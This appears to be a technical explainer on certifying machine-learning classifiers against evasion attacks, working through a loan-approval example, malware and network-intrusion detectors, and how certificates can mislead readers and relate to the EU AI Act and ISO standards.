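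The 2020 version works on single trees. The lender's three one-split trees can be rewritten as one tree with eight leaves, but the equivalent single tree for a boosted ensemble of hundreds of trees would be enormous. *Certifying machine learning models against evasion attacks by program analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2023) extends the approach to logistic regression and neural networks. In tests on public data sets, the method rarely reported a possible attack where none existed, and it handled cases too large for a competing method.

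### Pricing applicant B's options

Suppose the lender takes incomes from tax records, so B cannot change that figure. That leaves two rules.

| Option | Precondition | Change | Price | Price with document checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False ownership claim | B rents | "rents" becomes "owns" | $300 | $1,000 |
| Repayment | B pays $2,000 a month | payments fall to $1,750 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Either option alone wins approval, so c* is $300, the lower of the two prices. The lender wants a certificate for a budget of $500, and B's refusal doesn't have one.

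Suppose the lender now asks applicants for a copy of the property deed, and a convincing forgery costs $1,000. B's c* rises to $1,000, and the refusal has a certificate for $500. The lender hasn't retrained the model, so every row gets the same decision as before. No norm-ball certificate would reflect the improvement, because the false claim is still at distance 1.

B can still get the loan honestly by spending $3,000 on repayment, because the certificate covers only changes that cost up to $500. That limit separates lying from repayment because lying is cheaper. If B could reach $1,750 a month by paying off a $400 balance, a proof for $500 would have to rule out that repayment too. The lender would then do better to verify debts and leave repayment out of the rules.

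The budget also needs to be justified. If the loan is worth $1,500 to B, a forged deed for $1,000 still leaves a profit of $500, so a certificate that only covers changes costing up to $500 is too weak. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso suggest subtracting the expected loss from being caught. If the lender detects half of all forged deeds, the loan's expected value to B is $750, which is less than the $1,000 forgery even before any penalty.

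### What if the prices are wrong?

These prices are estimates. If the lender believes a forged deed costs $1,000 but someone sells one for $400, B can get the loan for less than $500. The proof is still mathematically correct, but it excluded a change B can afford.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso reply that the defender needs only a lower bound on prices, not exact ones. If the lender's estimate for every change is at or below the true price, then everything B can afford also looks affordable to the lender, and the proof covers it. The lender can also state how wrong the estimates may be. B's certificate for $500 holds as long as a forged deed and the repayment each cost more than $500, so it would still hold if an estimate of $1,000 for the deed were almost twice the true price.

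A lower bound is hard to get because it has to hold for the cheapest method anyone has thought of. For the home loans, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso assume that adding $1 to one's income costs $1. A year later, for the bank account applications, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues estimate that a fake payslip costs about $10. Applicant B would get the loan by stating an income of $69,000 instead of $60,000, which would cost $9,000 on the first estimate and $10 on the second. If the lender accepted payslips instead of using tax records, B's c* would be $10, and checking deeds would make no difference. The home-loan prices also include $100 for changing whether an applicant owns property, a third of what B's false claim costs here.

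Leaving a feature out of the rules amounts to setting an infinite price on changing it, which is the most dangerous kind of overestimate. Adding up the prices of separate changes can also overstate the total. A forger may charge less for a complete false identity than for the same documents sold separately, and a template that cost $1,000 to make costs almost nothing to reuse.

If the lender cautiously sets prices very low, more refusals lose their certificates, and a model trained to resist changes at those prices has to rely less on the features involved. At a price of zero, it can't use them at all unless other features already settle the decision. This can reduce accuracy, as it did for the blanked-out models, which lost 7 percentage points on the payments and about 12 on the home loans.

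The evidence on underestimating an attacker's budget in training is mixed. *Treant* reports that its trees were nearly as robust as possible even when the training budget was much smaller than the attacker's. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso found that an attacker with $1,000 could make high profits against neural networks trained for a budget of $10. They say the main limitation of their work is that it requires correct estimates of the attacker's prices, budget and gains. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues do not study the effect of wrong prices. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, published in November 2026, lists cost among the things that attacks on tabular data must consider, but it tests a narrower set of changes.

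Prices are also of little use for assessing changes that nobody chooses to make. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues object to using the breast cancer data as a robustness benchmark, because patients have no reason to deceive a model that diagnoses them. The objection is good if the threat is fraud, but a pathologist can still misjudge a grade by one step. Similarly, if a clerk ticks "owns" instead of "rents" on applicant B's form by mistake, B gets the loan however much a forged deed costs.

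## What do certificates on malware and network features cover?

An attacker disguises a malicious program by editing it, and the detector's input is a list of numbers that other software calculates from the edited file. Security researchers call the set of all programs the problem space and the set of all such lists the feature space. For a network intrusion detector, the problem space is the set of all possible traffic, and the features are summaries such as packet counts and durations. A norm-ball certificate covers a region of feature space, so its implications for programs or traffic depend on how far each possible edit moves the features.

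### One edit, hundreds of features

For images, the two spaces are almost the same, because anyone who finds a harmful change to the pixel values can write the new values back into the image. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that this doesn't work for programs. A list of features doesn't show how to build a program that has them, and such a program may not exist. They add that the size of a change means little, because users don't look at a program's bytes. A heavily altered program serves its author as well as a slightly altered one, as long as it still works.

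Many detectors use a byte histogram, which gives the share of a file made up by each of the 256 possible byte values. Adding bytes to the file can change hundreds of these features at once. For example, if a 100,000-byte file is 20% zeros and someone adds 25,000 nonzero bytes, the file grows to 125,000 bytes and the share of zeros falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The share of every other value missing from the added bytes also falls by a fifth, while other shares rise.

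An L-infinity ball around this file allows very different combinations. For example, all 256 shares can rise at once, although a real file's shares must add up to 1. The points that satisfy this rule form a slice of the ball with no volume, so a point chosen at random from the ball matches no file. These impossible points can cause false alarms, as can points that break the rules tying loan data together.

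### One hundred programs and 2,381 features

Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, tested norm-ball certificates on BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless programs, each with 2,381 features.

| Type of feature | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 5 | Entropy of the file (how random its bytes look) |
| Discrete | 34 | How often a byte value occurs |
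| Yes/no | 5 | Whether the file has a debug section |
| Categorical | 8 | Machine type |
| Memory-related | 16 | Size of the file |
| Hashed categories | 560 | Hash of the original file |
| Hashed categories with discrete values | 1,531 | Hash of the target system type |
| Null | 222 | |

They trained three small neural networks, each about 99% accurate. The smallest has no hidden layer, so its decision depends on a weighted sum of the features. The others have one hidden layer of 4 or 16 units. They ran two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, on each network for the same 100 randomly chosen programs. They set the radius as a percentage of each feature's range and varied which features could change. The table gives nnenum's results. NNV certified the same number of programs or up to seven fewer.

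| Features free to move | Radius | No hidden layer | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| All 2,381 | 0.05% | 61% | 73% | 71% |
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19% | 31% | 34% |
| 39 continuous and discrete | 0.1% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| 34 discrete | 0.5% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 34 discrete | 1% | 68% | 90% | 92% |
| 5 continuous | 5% | 84% | 97% | 96% |
| 5 continuous | 10% | 56% | 81% | 82% |

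For the smallest network at a radius of 0.1%, the certified share is 19% when all features can move and 96% when only the continuous and discrete ones can. Robinette and colleagues conclude that the type of feature affects the result. But the test with the higher share also frees only 39 features, 1.6% of the total. For a network without a hidden layer, the most that a ball can shift the score is

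largest shift = ε × Σ |weight × range|

where the sum runs over the features that can move. Holding 2,342 features fixed removes most of the terms, whatever their type.

The other rows can separate the two explanations, because a larger shift leaves fewer programs certified. Moving the discrete features by 0.5% left 90% certified, fewer than the 94% for moving everything by 0.01%, so the discrete features must contribute more than 2% of the full sum. Moving them by 1% left 68% certified, more than the 61% for moving everything by 0.05%, so they contribute less than 5%. They make up only 1.4% of the features, so an average discrete feature affects this network's score more than an average feature overall. By the same comparison, the five continuous features contribute between 0.5% and 1% of the sum, which is also more than their share of the features. The certified share of 96% is high because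 so few features could move, so it isn't evidence that these types are especially stable.

The same radius also allows changes of very different sizes in raw units. In an example from Robinette and colleagues, a feature that runs from 3 to 567 can move by ±0.56 at a radius of 0.1%. If the feature is a count, the certificate covers no change in it, because the ball contains no other whole number. A count needs a range of at least 1,000 for this radius to reach a neighboring value. Some discrete features in BODMAS have values up to 4.3 billion, and the same radius allows them to change by 4.3 million.

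Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to a yes/no feature has no meaningful counterpart in the program, which is one reason they also ran tests with fewer features. Failed proofs are also hard to interpret. NNV first tries 500 random points from the ball and counts the proof as failed if the network misclassifies any of them. Each point has 2,381 values, 2,091 of them for hashed features, and the procedure doesn't check whether any program has those values.

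### A radius without a link to the program

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,381 features of the same kind and applies randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over altered copies of a row. The paper presents the resulting L2 radius as a guarantee against tools that rewrite a program's code without changing what it does. That guarantee requires proof that no such rewriting moves the features farther than the radius, which the paper does not give.

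The experiments don't fill this gap. An undefended detector recognized 99.80% of the rewritten malicious programs and 99.77% of the originals, so the rewriting barely tested the defense. The smoothed detector's advantage appeared when Giri and colleagues also disturbed the features artificially. With 40% of the feature groups disturbed, it recognized 99.60% of the rewritten programs, while the undefended detector recognized 84.14%.

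The radius is also doubtful because Giri and colleagues calculate it with the usual smoothing formula, which assumes Gaussian noise on every feature. Their method sets a fifth of the feature groups to zero and adds noise to a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. Each feature therefore keeps its exact value in 72% of the copies, becomes zero in 20% and receives noise in 8%.

Suppose a detector calls a program malicious if one feature is at most 1, and a program's value is exactly 1. Noise pushes the value above 1 in about 4% of the copies, so the detector calls about 48 of 50 copies malicious. With a noise level of 0.3, the formula then gives a radius of just over 0.2. Yet if the feature rises to 1.001, well within that radius, the detector calls the 72% of copies that keep the exact value harmless, and the majority decision changes to harmless.

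### Certificates for edits to the file

A certificate can also cover changes to the file itself. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures the distance between two files as the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. An ordinary norm works poorly for byte sequences because it compares files position by position and requires them to have equal length. Inserting one byte near the start shifts every later byte, so the two files differ at almost every position even though their edit distance is 1.

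RS-Del makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte with a fixed probability, and takes a vote among the detector's decisions on what is left. The proof relies on the copies from which every edited byte has disappeared, because such a copy could equally have come from the original file. If d is the probability of deleting a byte and μ is the share of copies that get the winning decision, the share after r edits is at least

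μ − (1 − dʳ)

Huang and colleagues' detector classifies many copies of a file, each with bytes deleted at random. They get their best trade-off when each byte is deleted with probability d = 99.5%, so the detector sees only about one byte in 200 of each copy. The certificate covers r edits if the share of copies that agree, minus (1 − dʳ), is at least one half. For 128 edits, dʳ is 0.526, so at least 97.4% of the copies must agree. Even if all copies agree, the certificate covers at most 138 edits.

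On one collection of Windows programs, the smoothed detector was 96.5% accurate, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary one. The smoothed detector classified 91% of the files correctly with a certificate for 128 edits. On a second collection, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median certified radius of only 68 bytes. These guarantees hold with high probability.

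A detector's owner mostly needs certificates for malicious files, since few people want a harmless program to look malicious. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried different voting thresholds for the two classes. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing overall accuracy.

This certificate covers every file within the stated number of edits, so unlike a ball in feature space, it doesn't require an estimate of how an edit changes histograms, entropy or hashed columns. For a 10-kilobyte file, it covers more than 10^606 files. Many of them no longer run, so false alarms can occur here too. The method suits detectors that read raw bytes, like the one in these tests. Software that calculates features from a file's header and sections could extract little from a copy that has lost 99.5% of its bytes.

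The main weakness is the small radius. The median radius in the first collection, 137 bytes, is about 0.06% of the file. Huang and colleagues note that 83% of the matches from a widely used set of detection rules depend on fewer than 128 bytes, so edits of this size matter. But Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, object that the strongest attacks usually change thousands of bytes.

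Gibert and colleagues cut the file into chunks of equal size, classify each chunk separately and take a majority vote. A replaced block of p bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p ÷ chunk size⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each of these chunks can switch its vote, so the decision is safe if the malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ. No randomness is involved, and the certificate is exact. Suppose a file has 200 chunks of 512 bytes, and 140 of them vote "malicious". The lead is 80, so Δ can be as large as 40, and the certificate covers the replacement of any block of up to 19,968 bytes. For inserted content, the method first pads the file's sections so that new material fills chunks of its own. Inserted chunks add votes but don't change existing ones, so a lead of Δ is enough.

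This certificate covers far larger edits than RS-Del does, but only if the edits are concentrated. Under the formula, even a two-byte replacement counts as two chunks, so twenty such replacements in different places use up the whole allowance in the example. RS-Del covers 128 edits wherever they are. Huang and colleagues criticize an earlier chunk-based method because many published attacks change more than one block.

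Neither method accounts for whether the edited program works. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) starts with a list of modifications that always produce a valid program. It calls a detector robust with probability p if the best possible attacker who uses only that list fails with probability p. This definition describes realistic changes much better than a radius does. But a trained attacker's failure rate is only an upper limit on p, because a better attacker might fail less often.

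### Properties that hold for every input

Each of these certificates applies to a single file. New malware often differs from the programs in a test set, so last year's high certified accuracy may not carry over to the files that arrive today. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore trains detectors to satisfy rules for all possible inputs and proves that they do. In three of these rules, F is the detector's score, and a score of zero or more means "malicious".

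| Property | What must hold for all inputs x and x′ |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If x′ has a higher value of one chosen feature and is otherwise equal to x, then F(x) ≤ F(x′) |
| Stability | If x and x′ differ only in one chosen feature, then F(x) and F(x′) differ by at most c |
| High confidence | If x and x′ differ only in features that are cheap to change, and the detector is at least (say) 98% confident that x is malicious, then F(x′) ≥ 0 |

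None of these rules has a radius, since monotonicity covers an increase of any size and stability covers any change to the chosen feature. Because the rules hold at every input, we can apply them to one change after another. If a detector is monotone in each of ten features, raising all ten can't lower the score. If changing either of two features alone can move the score by at most 0.5, changing both can move it by at most 1, so a program with a score of 1.2 stays malicious whatever values the two features take.

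Training alternates between fitting the model and correcting violations of a required rule. For example, a detector for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers should never lower a page's score because the page starts more background tasks. If the verifier finds that a page with one task scores higher than an otherwise identical page with three, the training program turns this counterexample into a constraint on the model's parameters and retrains the model under it. This repeats until the verifier proves that the model follows the rule.

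The loss of accuracy was modest. Chen, Wang and colleagues enforced five properties at once on a detector of Twitter spam accounts. Its detection rate was 5.4% lower than an ordinary XGBoost model's, and its false alarm rate on honest accounts was 0.1% higher.

These properties are still defined on features. When someone adds content to a program, monotonicity covers the result only if the addition doesn't lower any feature that counts as suspicious. In the histogram example, adding bytes lowered the share of zeros, so a detector that is monotone in that share could still change its decision. The high confidence property doesn't cover a malicious program for which the detector's confidence is 90%.

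Gimenez and colleagues make a guarantee about features apply to the program itself by choosing features to fit the allowed edits. They list these edits and require that none of them can lower any feature. If the detector's score also never falls when a feature rises, these two conditions are enough to prove that no sequence of the listed edits, however long, can change a "malicious" decision to "harmless".

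Few common features qualify. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 by hand, such as the number of sections in a file, assuming that attackers don't have access to the malware's source code. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes byte histograms. The table shows a ranking score (50% is chance, 100% is perfect) and the share of 200 malicious programs that none of eight attacks could disguise.

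| Model | 40 features: ranking | 40 features: resisted | EMBER: ranking | EMBER: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

Only the result for the monotone model with the 40 features is proven, and that model is much worse than the others at telling malicious programs from harmless ones. Making the model monotone gave no protection with EMBER's features, because edits could lower the values of some of them.

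The proof also depends on the list of edits. If attackers learn to replace one function call with an equivalent one, the count of the first call falls and the guarantee no longer applies. Gimenez and colleagues suggest combining the two counts into one feature that the replacement doesn't change. Their method, ERDALT, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. On EMBER it reached a ranking score of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of the attacks. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples include every way an edit can change the features, so in practice it isn't a certificate.

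### Smoothing what a network attacker can set

For network data, a ball over only the features an attacker controls is a compromise between a ball over all features and a list of edits. Someone who sends traffic chooses the size and number of the packets, but not how the remote server replies. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) adds noise only to features that the attacker can set directly. The detectors are two 8-billion-parameter language models that read a connection's features as text and name the type of attack.

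The noise gives an L2 certificate, while Li's attacker may change each of these features by up to ε. With k such features, the attacker can move at most ε × √k in L2 distance. The table gives the share of connections that the models classified correctly and certified at this distance for ε = 0.05.

| Data set | All features | Attacker's features | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
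| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 0.260 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| RT-IoT2022, more noisy training copies | 83 | 27 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

On RT-IoT2022, a data set of traffic from connected devices, the models were too unstable under noise to give useful certificates until Li doubled the number of noisy copies in training.

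Li reports an advantage of up to 72 percentage points over noise on all features, but the models in that comparison were trained with noise only on the attacker's features. Against models trained with noise on all features, the advantage on CIC-IDS-2018 at a radius of 0.05 was 19 points for LLaMA3-8B and 4 for Qwen3-8B. On HIKARI-2021, noise on all features certified 99% of connections for LLaMA3-8B, compared with 82% for noise on the attacker's features. A certificate over all features also covers every change of the same size to the attacker's features, so noise on all features gave LLaMA3-8B a broader guarantee for more connections on that dataset.

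Li also tried adding noise to randomly chosen features. For models trained with noise on every feature, this certified 72.0% of connections on average, compared with 70.0% for noise on the features the attacker can change. The random selection leaves out most of those features, so its slightly higher percentage doesn't mean better protection.

For XGBoost trained without noise, the method certified 53%, 67% and 74% of connections on the three data sets at a radius of 0.05. Adding noise to all features certified 73%, 73% and 3%, so neither method was consistently better.

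Even for features the attacker controls, the certificate leaves out changes that are easy to make. Five of the 14 such features in CIC-IDS-2018 are TCP flags, yes/no markers in a packet's header. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags because a radius of at most 0.15 cannot move one from 0 to 1. But the attacker can set a flag directly, and the certificate does not cover that change. The certificate also treats port numbers as quantities, although they are in effect names. If they run from 0 to 65,535, ε = 0.05 allows a change of about 3,277, so the range around port 443 includes port 3000 but not port 8080.

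More noise can extend a certificate to cover changes to flags. With four times as much noise, Qwen3-8B's median certified radius on HIKARI-2021 was 1.83, more than the distance of 1.41 needed to change both flags that an attacker controls. Li left out two other common data sets because one-hot encoding had split their categories into many columns, so the budget no longer had a clear meaning.

### Fields that follow from the attacker's choices

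The July certificate assumes that every other feature stays fixed, but some of them depend on what the attacker changes, just as the debt-to-income ratio depends on income. If a connection carries 100 packets in 10 seconds and the attacker sends five more in the same time, the rate rises from 10 packets per second to 10.5. Li classes flow rates as features that an attacker can influence only indirectly, so they receive no noise, and the certificate doesn't cover the row with the new rate.

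A later paper by the same author, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, September 2026), changes the attacker's features by up to ε and then recalculates totals, averages and rates so that the row is consistent. Li states that ε limits only the original change and that the recalculated fields can move farther. For example, if 10 packets are sent in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2, the rate rises from 50 to 100 per second. If durations in the data run up to 120 seconds and rates up to 500 per second, the scaled duration changes by less than 0.001 and the scaled rate by 0.1. Li adds that even a consistent row may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

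This work uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. One of its methods needs no radius, like the fraud models with blanked-out features, though the work gives no norm-ball certificate. In this method, the detector reads only fields that the attacker cannot change, either directly or through recalculation. These fields never changed in 180 attack attempts on RT-IoT2022, but restricting the detector to them lowered accuracy by 7 to 14 percentage points.

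When only the fields that the attacker sets directly were removed, recalculated fields still carried the attacker's changes into the detector, and the share of label sets that contained the right answer fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points under attack. Li's September paper finds those recalculated fields by making random changes and recording which other columns change. This search could miss a dependency that appears only for unusual values, and the detector would then read a field that an attacker can change.

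## How can a correct certificate give false assurance?

Usually, a verifier proves something about one row, a data scientist summarizes the results for many rows, and a manager or regulator reads the summary. If details are lost along the way, readers can come to believe something false even though every proof is correct.

### From the verifier to the summary

"Certified at 0.05" fairly summarizes applicant A's certificate for someone who knows the distance and the scaling. If a clerk swaps two digits and enters A's monthly debt as $5,100 instead of $1,500, the ratio becomes 1.02 and the model rejects the application. If a manager shortens the summary to "robust", readers may assume that a typing error like this would not change A's approval.

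Readers can also mistake an average radius for a minimum. If five applicants have an r* of 0.09 and five have an r* of 0.01, the average is 0.05, but half the applicants have no certificate at that radius. For someone who earns $5,000 a month, a change of 0.01 in the debt ratio is $50 of monthly debt. Reporting the share of applicants certified at several radii would show that half have a radius well below the average.

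Results on test rows are weak evidence about any particular future applicant. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an international standard on formal proofs, notes that such guarantees don't extend from one test sample to others. Even the overall share of inputs that can be certified is uncertain. In one of their malware tests, Robinette and colleagues certified 96 of 100 randomly chosen programs, so sampling error alone leaves the share for the whole collection between about 90% and 98%. The share can also change when the population does. If interest rates rise and more applicants have debt ratios just below 0.35, a smaller share of applicants will have certificates, even though the model is the same.

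The lender could instead run the verifier on each application as it arrives. A certificate would then show that the decision is stable, but not that it is correct, because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay. Certified accuracy counts only correct decisions, so the lender can't yet compute it for new applicants.

Horváth and colleagues prove the randomized smoothing certificate only for the smoothed model, but people may assume it also covers the original. Suppose the lender's original model wrongly refuses anyone with a debt ratio between 0.310 and 0.311. Few noisy copies of A's row fall in that range, so A's smoothed radius drops only from 0.039 to 0.038. Yet the original model would refuse A if the ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.3105. If the lender tests the smoothed model but deploys the original, the certificate doesn't apply to the lender's decisions.

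Certificates from smoothing by random sampling can also be wrong by chance. At the usual confidence of 99.9% per row, up to ten of 10,000 applicants' certificates could be wrong on average.

An old radius can also mislead if the scaling changes at deployment. Suppose the lender tested its model with incomes divided by $200,000, and the deployed software divides them by $400,000 and converts the thresholds to match. Someone who finds "0.05" in A's file and multiplies it by the new divisor will conclude that A's income could fall by $20,000 without a refusal. But the proof covered a fall of only $10,000, and the model refuses A at any income of $45,000 or less. If the software didn't convert the thresholds, the model would refuse A at the current income of $60,000, which would become 0.15, below the old threshold of 0.225.

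### A certificate for a false application

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point out that the radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different class, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an altered input that fools the model. The starting input may itself be the altered one. Altered and unaltered inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show which kind the model received, a problem they call "detection without distinction".

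In lending, a correct certificate can give false assurance when an applicant lies. Applicant B falsely claims to own a home, and the model approves the application. The nearest row with a different decision is one where scaled income has fallen from 0.30 to 0.225, so the false application has a certificate for any radius below 0.075. Applicant A, who told the truth, has a certificate only up to 0.05.

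Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that altered inputs may tend to have smaller certificates, because attacks often stop close to a decision boundary, but they stress that no theory guarantees this. The pattern is especially unreliable for tables, because changing a category can move a row far past the boundary, whereas the smallest successful change to an image leaves it just across.

A joint certificate that allows one category to change would be more informative here. The proof would fail for B's false application because the decision depends on the housing answer. It would also fail for an honest homeowner with the same figures, so the lender couldn't use the failure to tell who lied, but would learn which answer to check.

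Cullen and colleagues have two further objections. An attacker may work with a different distance from the one in the proof. With d features, an L2 certificate of radius r covers every L-infinity change only up to

r ÷ √d

so with 100 features, an L2 radius of 0.05 guarantees protection against L-infinity changes of up to 0.005. Certificates can also help attackers, because the radius shows them where not to search. Cullen and colleagues conclude that using certificates may even make a system less secure.

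Their proposals concern how people use certificates as well as how researchers produce them:

- Only people with trusted access to the model should see the certificates, and organizations should treat them as one input to continuous risk management.
- Researchers should compare methods by computing time, memory and how easily the work can run in parallel, as an annual competition for neural network verifiers already does for one family of methods.
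- Tests should use data that resemble real applications and explain what a radius contains. A ball of radius 2 might include every other sample in one data set and none in another.
- Certificates should match the attacker's actual options, which may require distances other than norms, and should extend beyond classifiers.
- Developers should build open code that others can audit. Cullen and colleagues' model is OpenDP, a shared software project for privacy guarantees.

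### Which objections apply to tables?

The argument about altered inputs and the need to explain what a radius contains apply to any classifier. The formula for converting between distances holds for numerical columns, but it doesn't protect against a single false answer that can be arbitrarily large. The proposal on code also matters for trees, because a rounding difference between the verifier and the deployed model can put a row on the other side of a threshold.

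Other parts of the argument come from work on images and neural networks. Cullen and colleagues treat the radius as a reliable guide to how easily someone could detect an attack and how much it would cost. But for applicant B, the lie is much farther away than honest repayment and costs much less. The paper gives rotating or shifting a picture as an example of a change that norms handle badly. The nearest equivalent in a table is an event that changes several columns, such as a pay cut. The paper also says that exact methods require major changes to training and limit the choice of model. But verifiers for tree ensembles can work on an ordinary trained model, although an exact answer may take a long time.

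Cullen and colleagues argue that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable, actionable information from current methods. For tabular data, even that absence needs checking, because a proof can fail for reasons that don't justify distrusting the decision. For example, the proof may have to cover an impossible applicant with 2.6 late payments, or a 19-year-old applicant may be close to the legal minimum age for a loan.

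The advice to keep certificates private also has a drawback in lending. Although a dishonest applicant can learn from a refusal's certificate that slightly false figures are useless, an honest one can use it to see that a small repayment won't be enough.

### What a careful reader can rely on

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate improves security even if the protection is incomplete, but they think the word "guarantee" is likely to create a "false sense of security" and make developers complacent. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge the same danger for practitioners who use their guarantees. Cullen and colleagues don't measure how users interpret certificates, so their prediction is a judgment about people's behavior. The prediction is also no reason to discard a proof that someone reads correctly.

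A correct certificate guarantees that no search will find a counterexample within its stated set. Attack results don't provide this guarantee, and on Chen and colleagues' spam data they overstated the average safety margin about 35-fold. When an exact solver fails to prove a decision stable, it returns a specific row as a counterexample. Staff can then check whether the row is impossible, the change in decision is justified, or the model is at fault.

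Certificates also allow fair comparisons if the models are tested the same way. ISO/IEC requires the networks to perform the same task, and the test to use the same domain and prove the same objective. If one lender divides income by $200,000 and another by $2,000,000, testing both models at ε = 0.05 doesn't meet these conditions, because it allows an income change of $10,000 for the first model and $100,000 for the second. Testing both with an income change of $10,000 and a debt ratio change of 5 percentage points would meet them.

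A certificate can handle altered inputs if the alteration has a firm limit. If someone moved a row by at most 0.05, the original row lies within 0.05 of the one the lender received, because distance is the same in both directions. A certificate at 0.05 for the received row therefore proves that the original row would have had the same decision. The lender doesn't need to know whether anyone altered the row. For the same reason, a clinic can certify a blood pressure reading without knowing the reading's actual error.

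Cullen and colleagues agree that an attacker limited in this way can't change the decision. The disagreement is about whether anyone can justify assuming that limit. A clinic that has tested its blood pressure cuffs may be able to justify it, but a lender that accepts applicants' answers about housing without proof can't.

Unlike a norm distance, the price of changing an application can depend on the direction of the change. Falsely claiming to own a home costs applicant B $300, while an owner could claim to rent for nothing. To certify a received application for a budget of $500, the lender has to search all the honest rows that someone could have turned into it for $500 or less. For B's false application, the search finds a renter with a debt ratio of 0.40, whom the model refuses, so the lender knows to ask for the deed before approving the loan.

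### What the EU AI Act requires of a credit model

The EU's AI Act classifies the evaluation of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorized third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to cause a mistake.

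*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) places accidental errors under paragraph 4 of Article 15 and adversarial examples under paragraph 5. A clerk's swapped digits would therefore fall under paragraph 4, and a deliberately constructed application under paragraph 5. It is less clear whether a plain lie about housing exploits a vulnerability of the system. Article 15 sets no distance, radius or list of changes for either paragraph, and Nolte and colleagues note that it leaves the required level of robustness open. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

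The duties apply to the whole system, not only the model, so measures such as checking deeds also matter, even though they don't change any norm-ball certificate.

A credit lender doesn't have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses in the same annex of the Act. The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national authorities. A system in use before the new date generally has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly, so a lender that retrains its model will have to consider whether the retraining is such a change.

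### What the standards leave to the developer

The ISO/IEC 24029 standards concern neural networks, so they don't directly cover the boosted trees common in credit scoring. The first part, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), describes ways to find the largest region in which a network's output is stable. It discusses data perturbations in an informative annex, which sets no requirements.

The second part, the 2023 standard on formal proofs, requires a stability test to have a stated set of inputs, a stated set of outputs and a stated property that should hold. The developer has to define the inputs through clearly described attributes and should set limits on them. According to the standard, a stability test is well suited to regions where the expected answer is known to be similar. An age interval from 14 to 22 would not be such a region if the law forbids lending to minors.

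A draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical tests and explicitly includes tabular data. It says that no exhaustive list of ways to specify the conditions is possible, because the conditions depend on the use. Developers must specify the perturbations, and should justify them and describe their type, variability and intensity. They must also justify the thresholds for passing, and test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as single ones. A lender following the draft could not simply copy ε = 0.05 from a research paper.

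Under the draft, developers should also check whether different hardware or software has affected robustness at deployment, and must regularly repeat the assessment on data that represent current use. For the lender, this would mean testing again when applicants' debts rise or the software changes its scaling.

Neither the AI Act nor these standards specify which changes a credit model must withstand. The European standards for the Act are unfinished and may become more specific. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft cybersecurity standard from May 2026, has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about what attackers know, and acceptance criteria, but states that its measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization*, a Luxembourg overview from July 2026, lists no separate robustness standard among the main European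 standards published or in development. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on such a standard began on August 4, 2026.

### What a certificate report should state

Until someone prescribes a set of changes, the report has to make the chosen set clear. The table shows what the lender could write about its certificates at ε = 0.05.

| Item | The lender's entry |
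|---|---|
| Model and scaling | The deployed three-tree model, without smoothing; income divided by a fixed $200,000 |
| Changes in raw units | Up to $10,000 of annual income and 5 percentage points of debt ratio, in either direction |
| Categories | No change of housing answer |
| Constraints | None; the verifier lets the ratio change independently of income |
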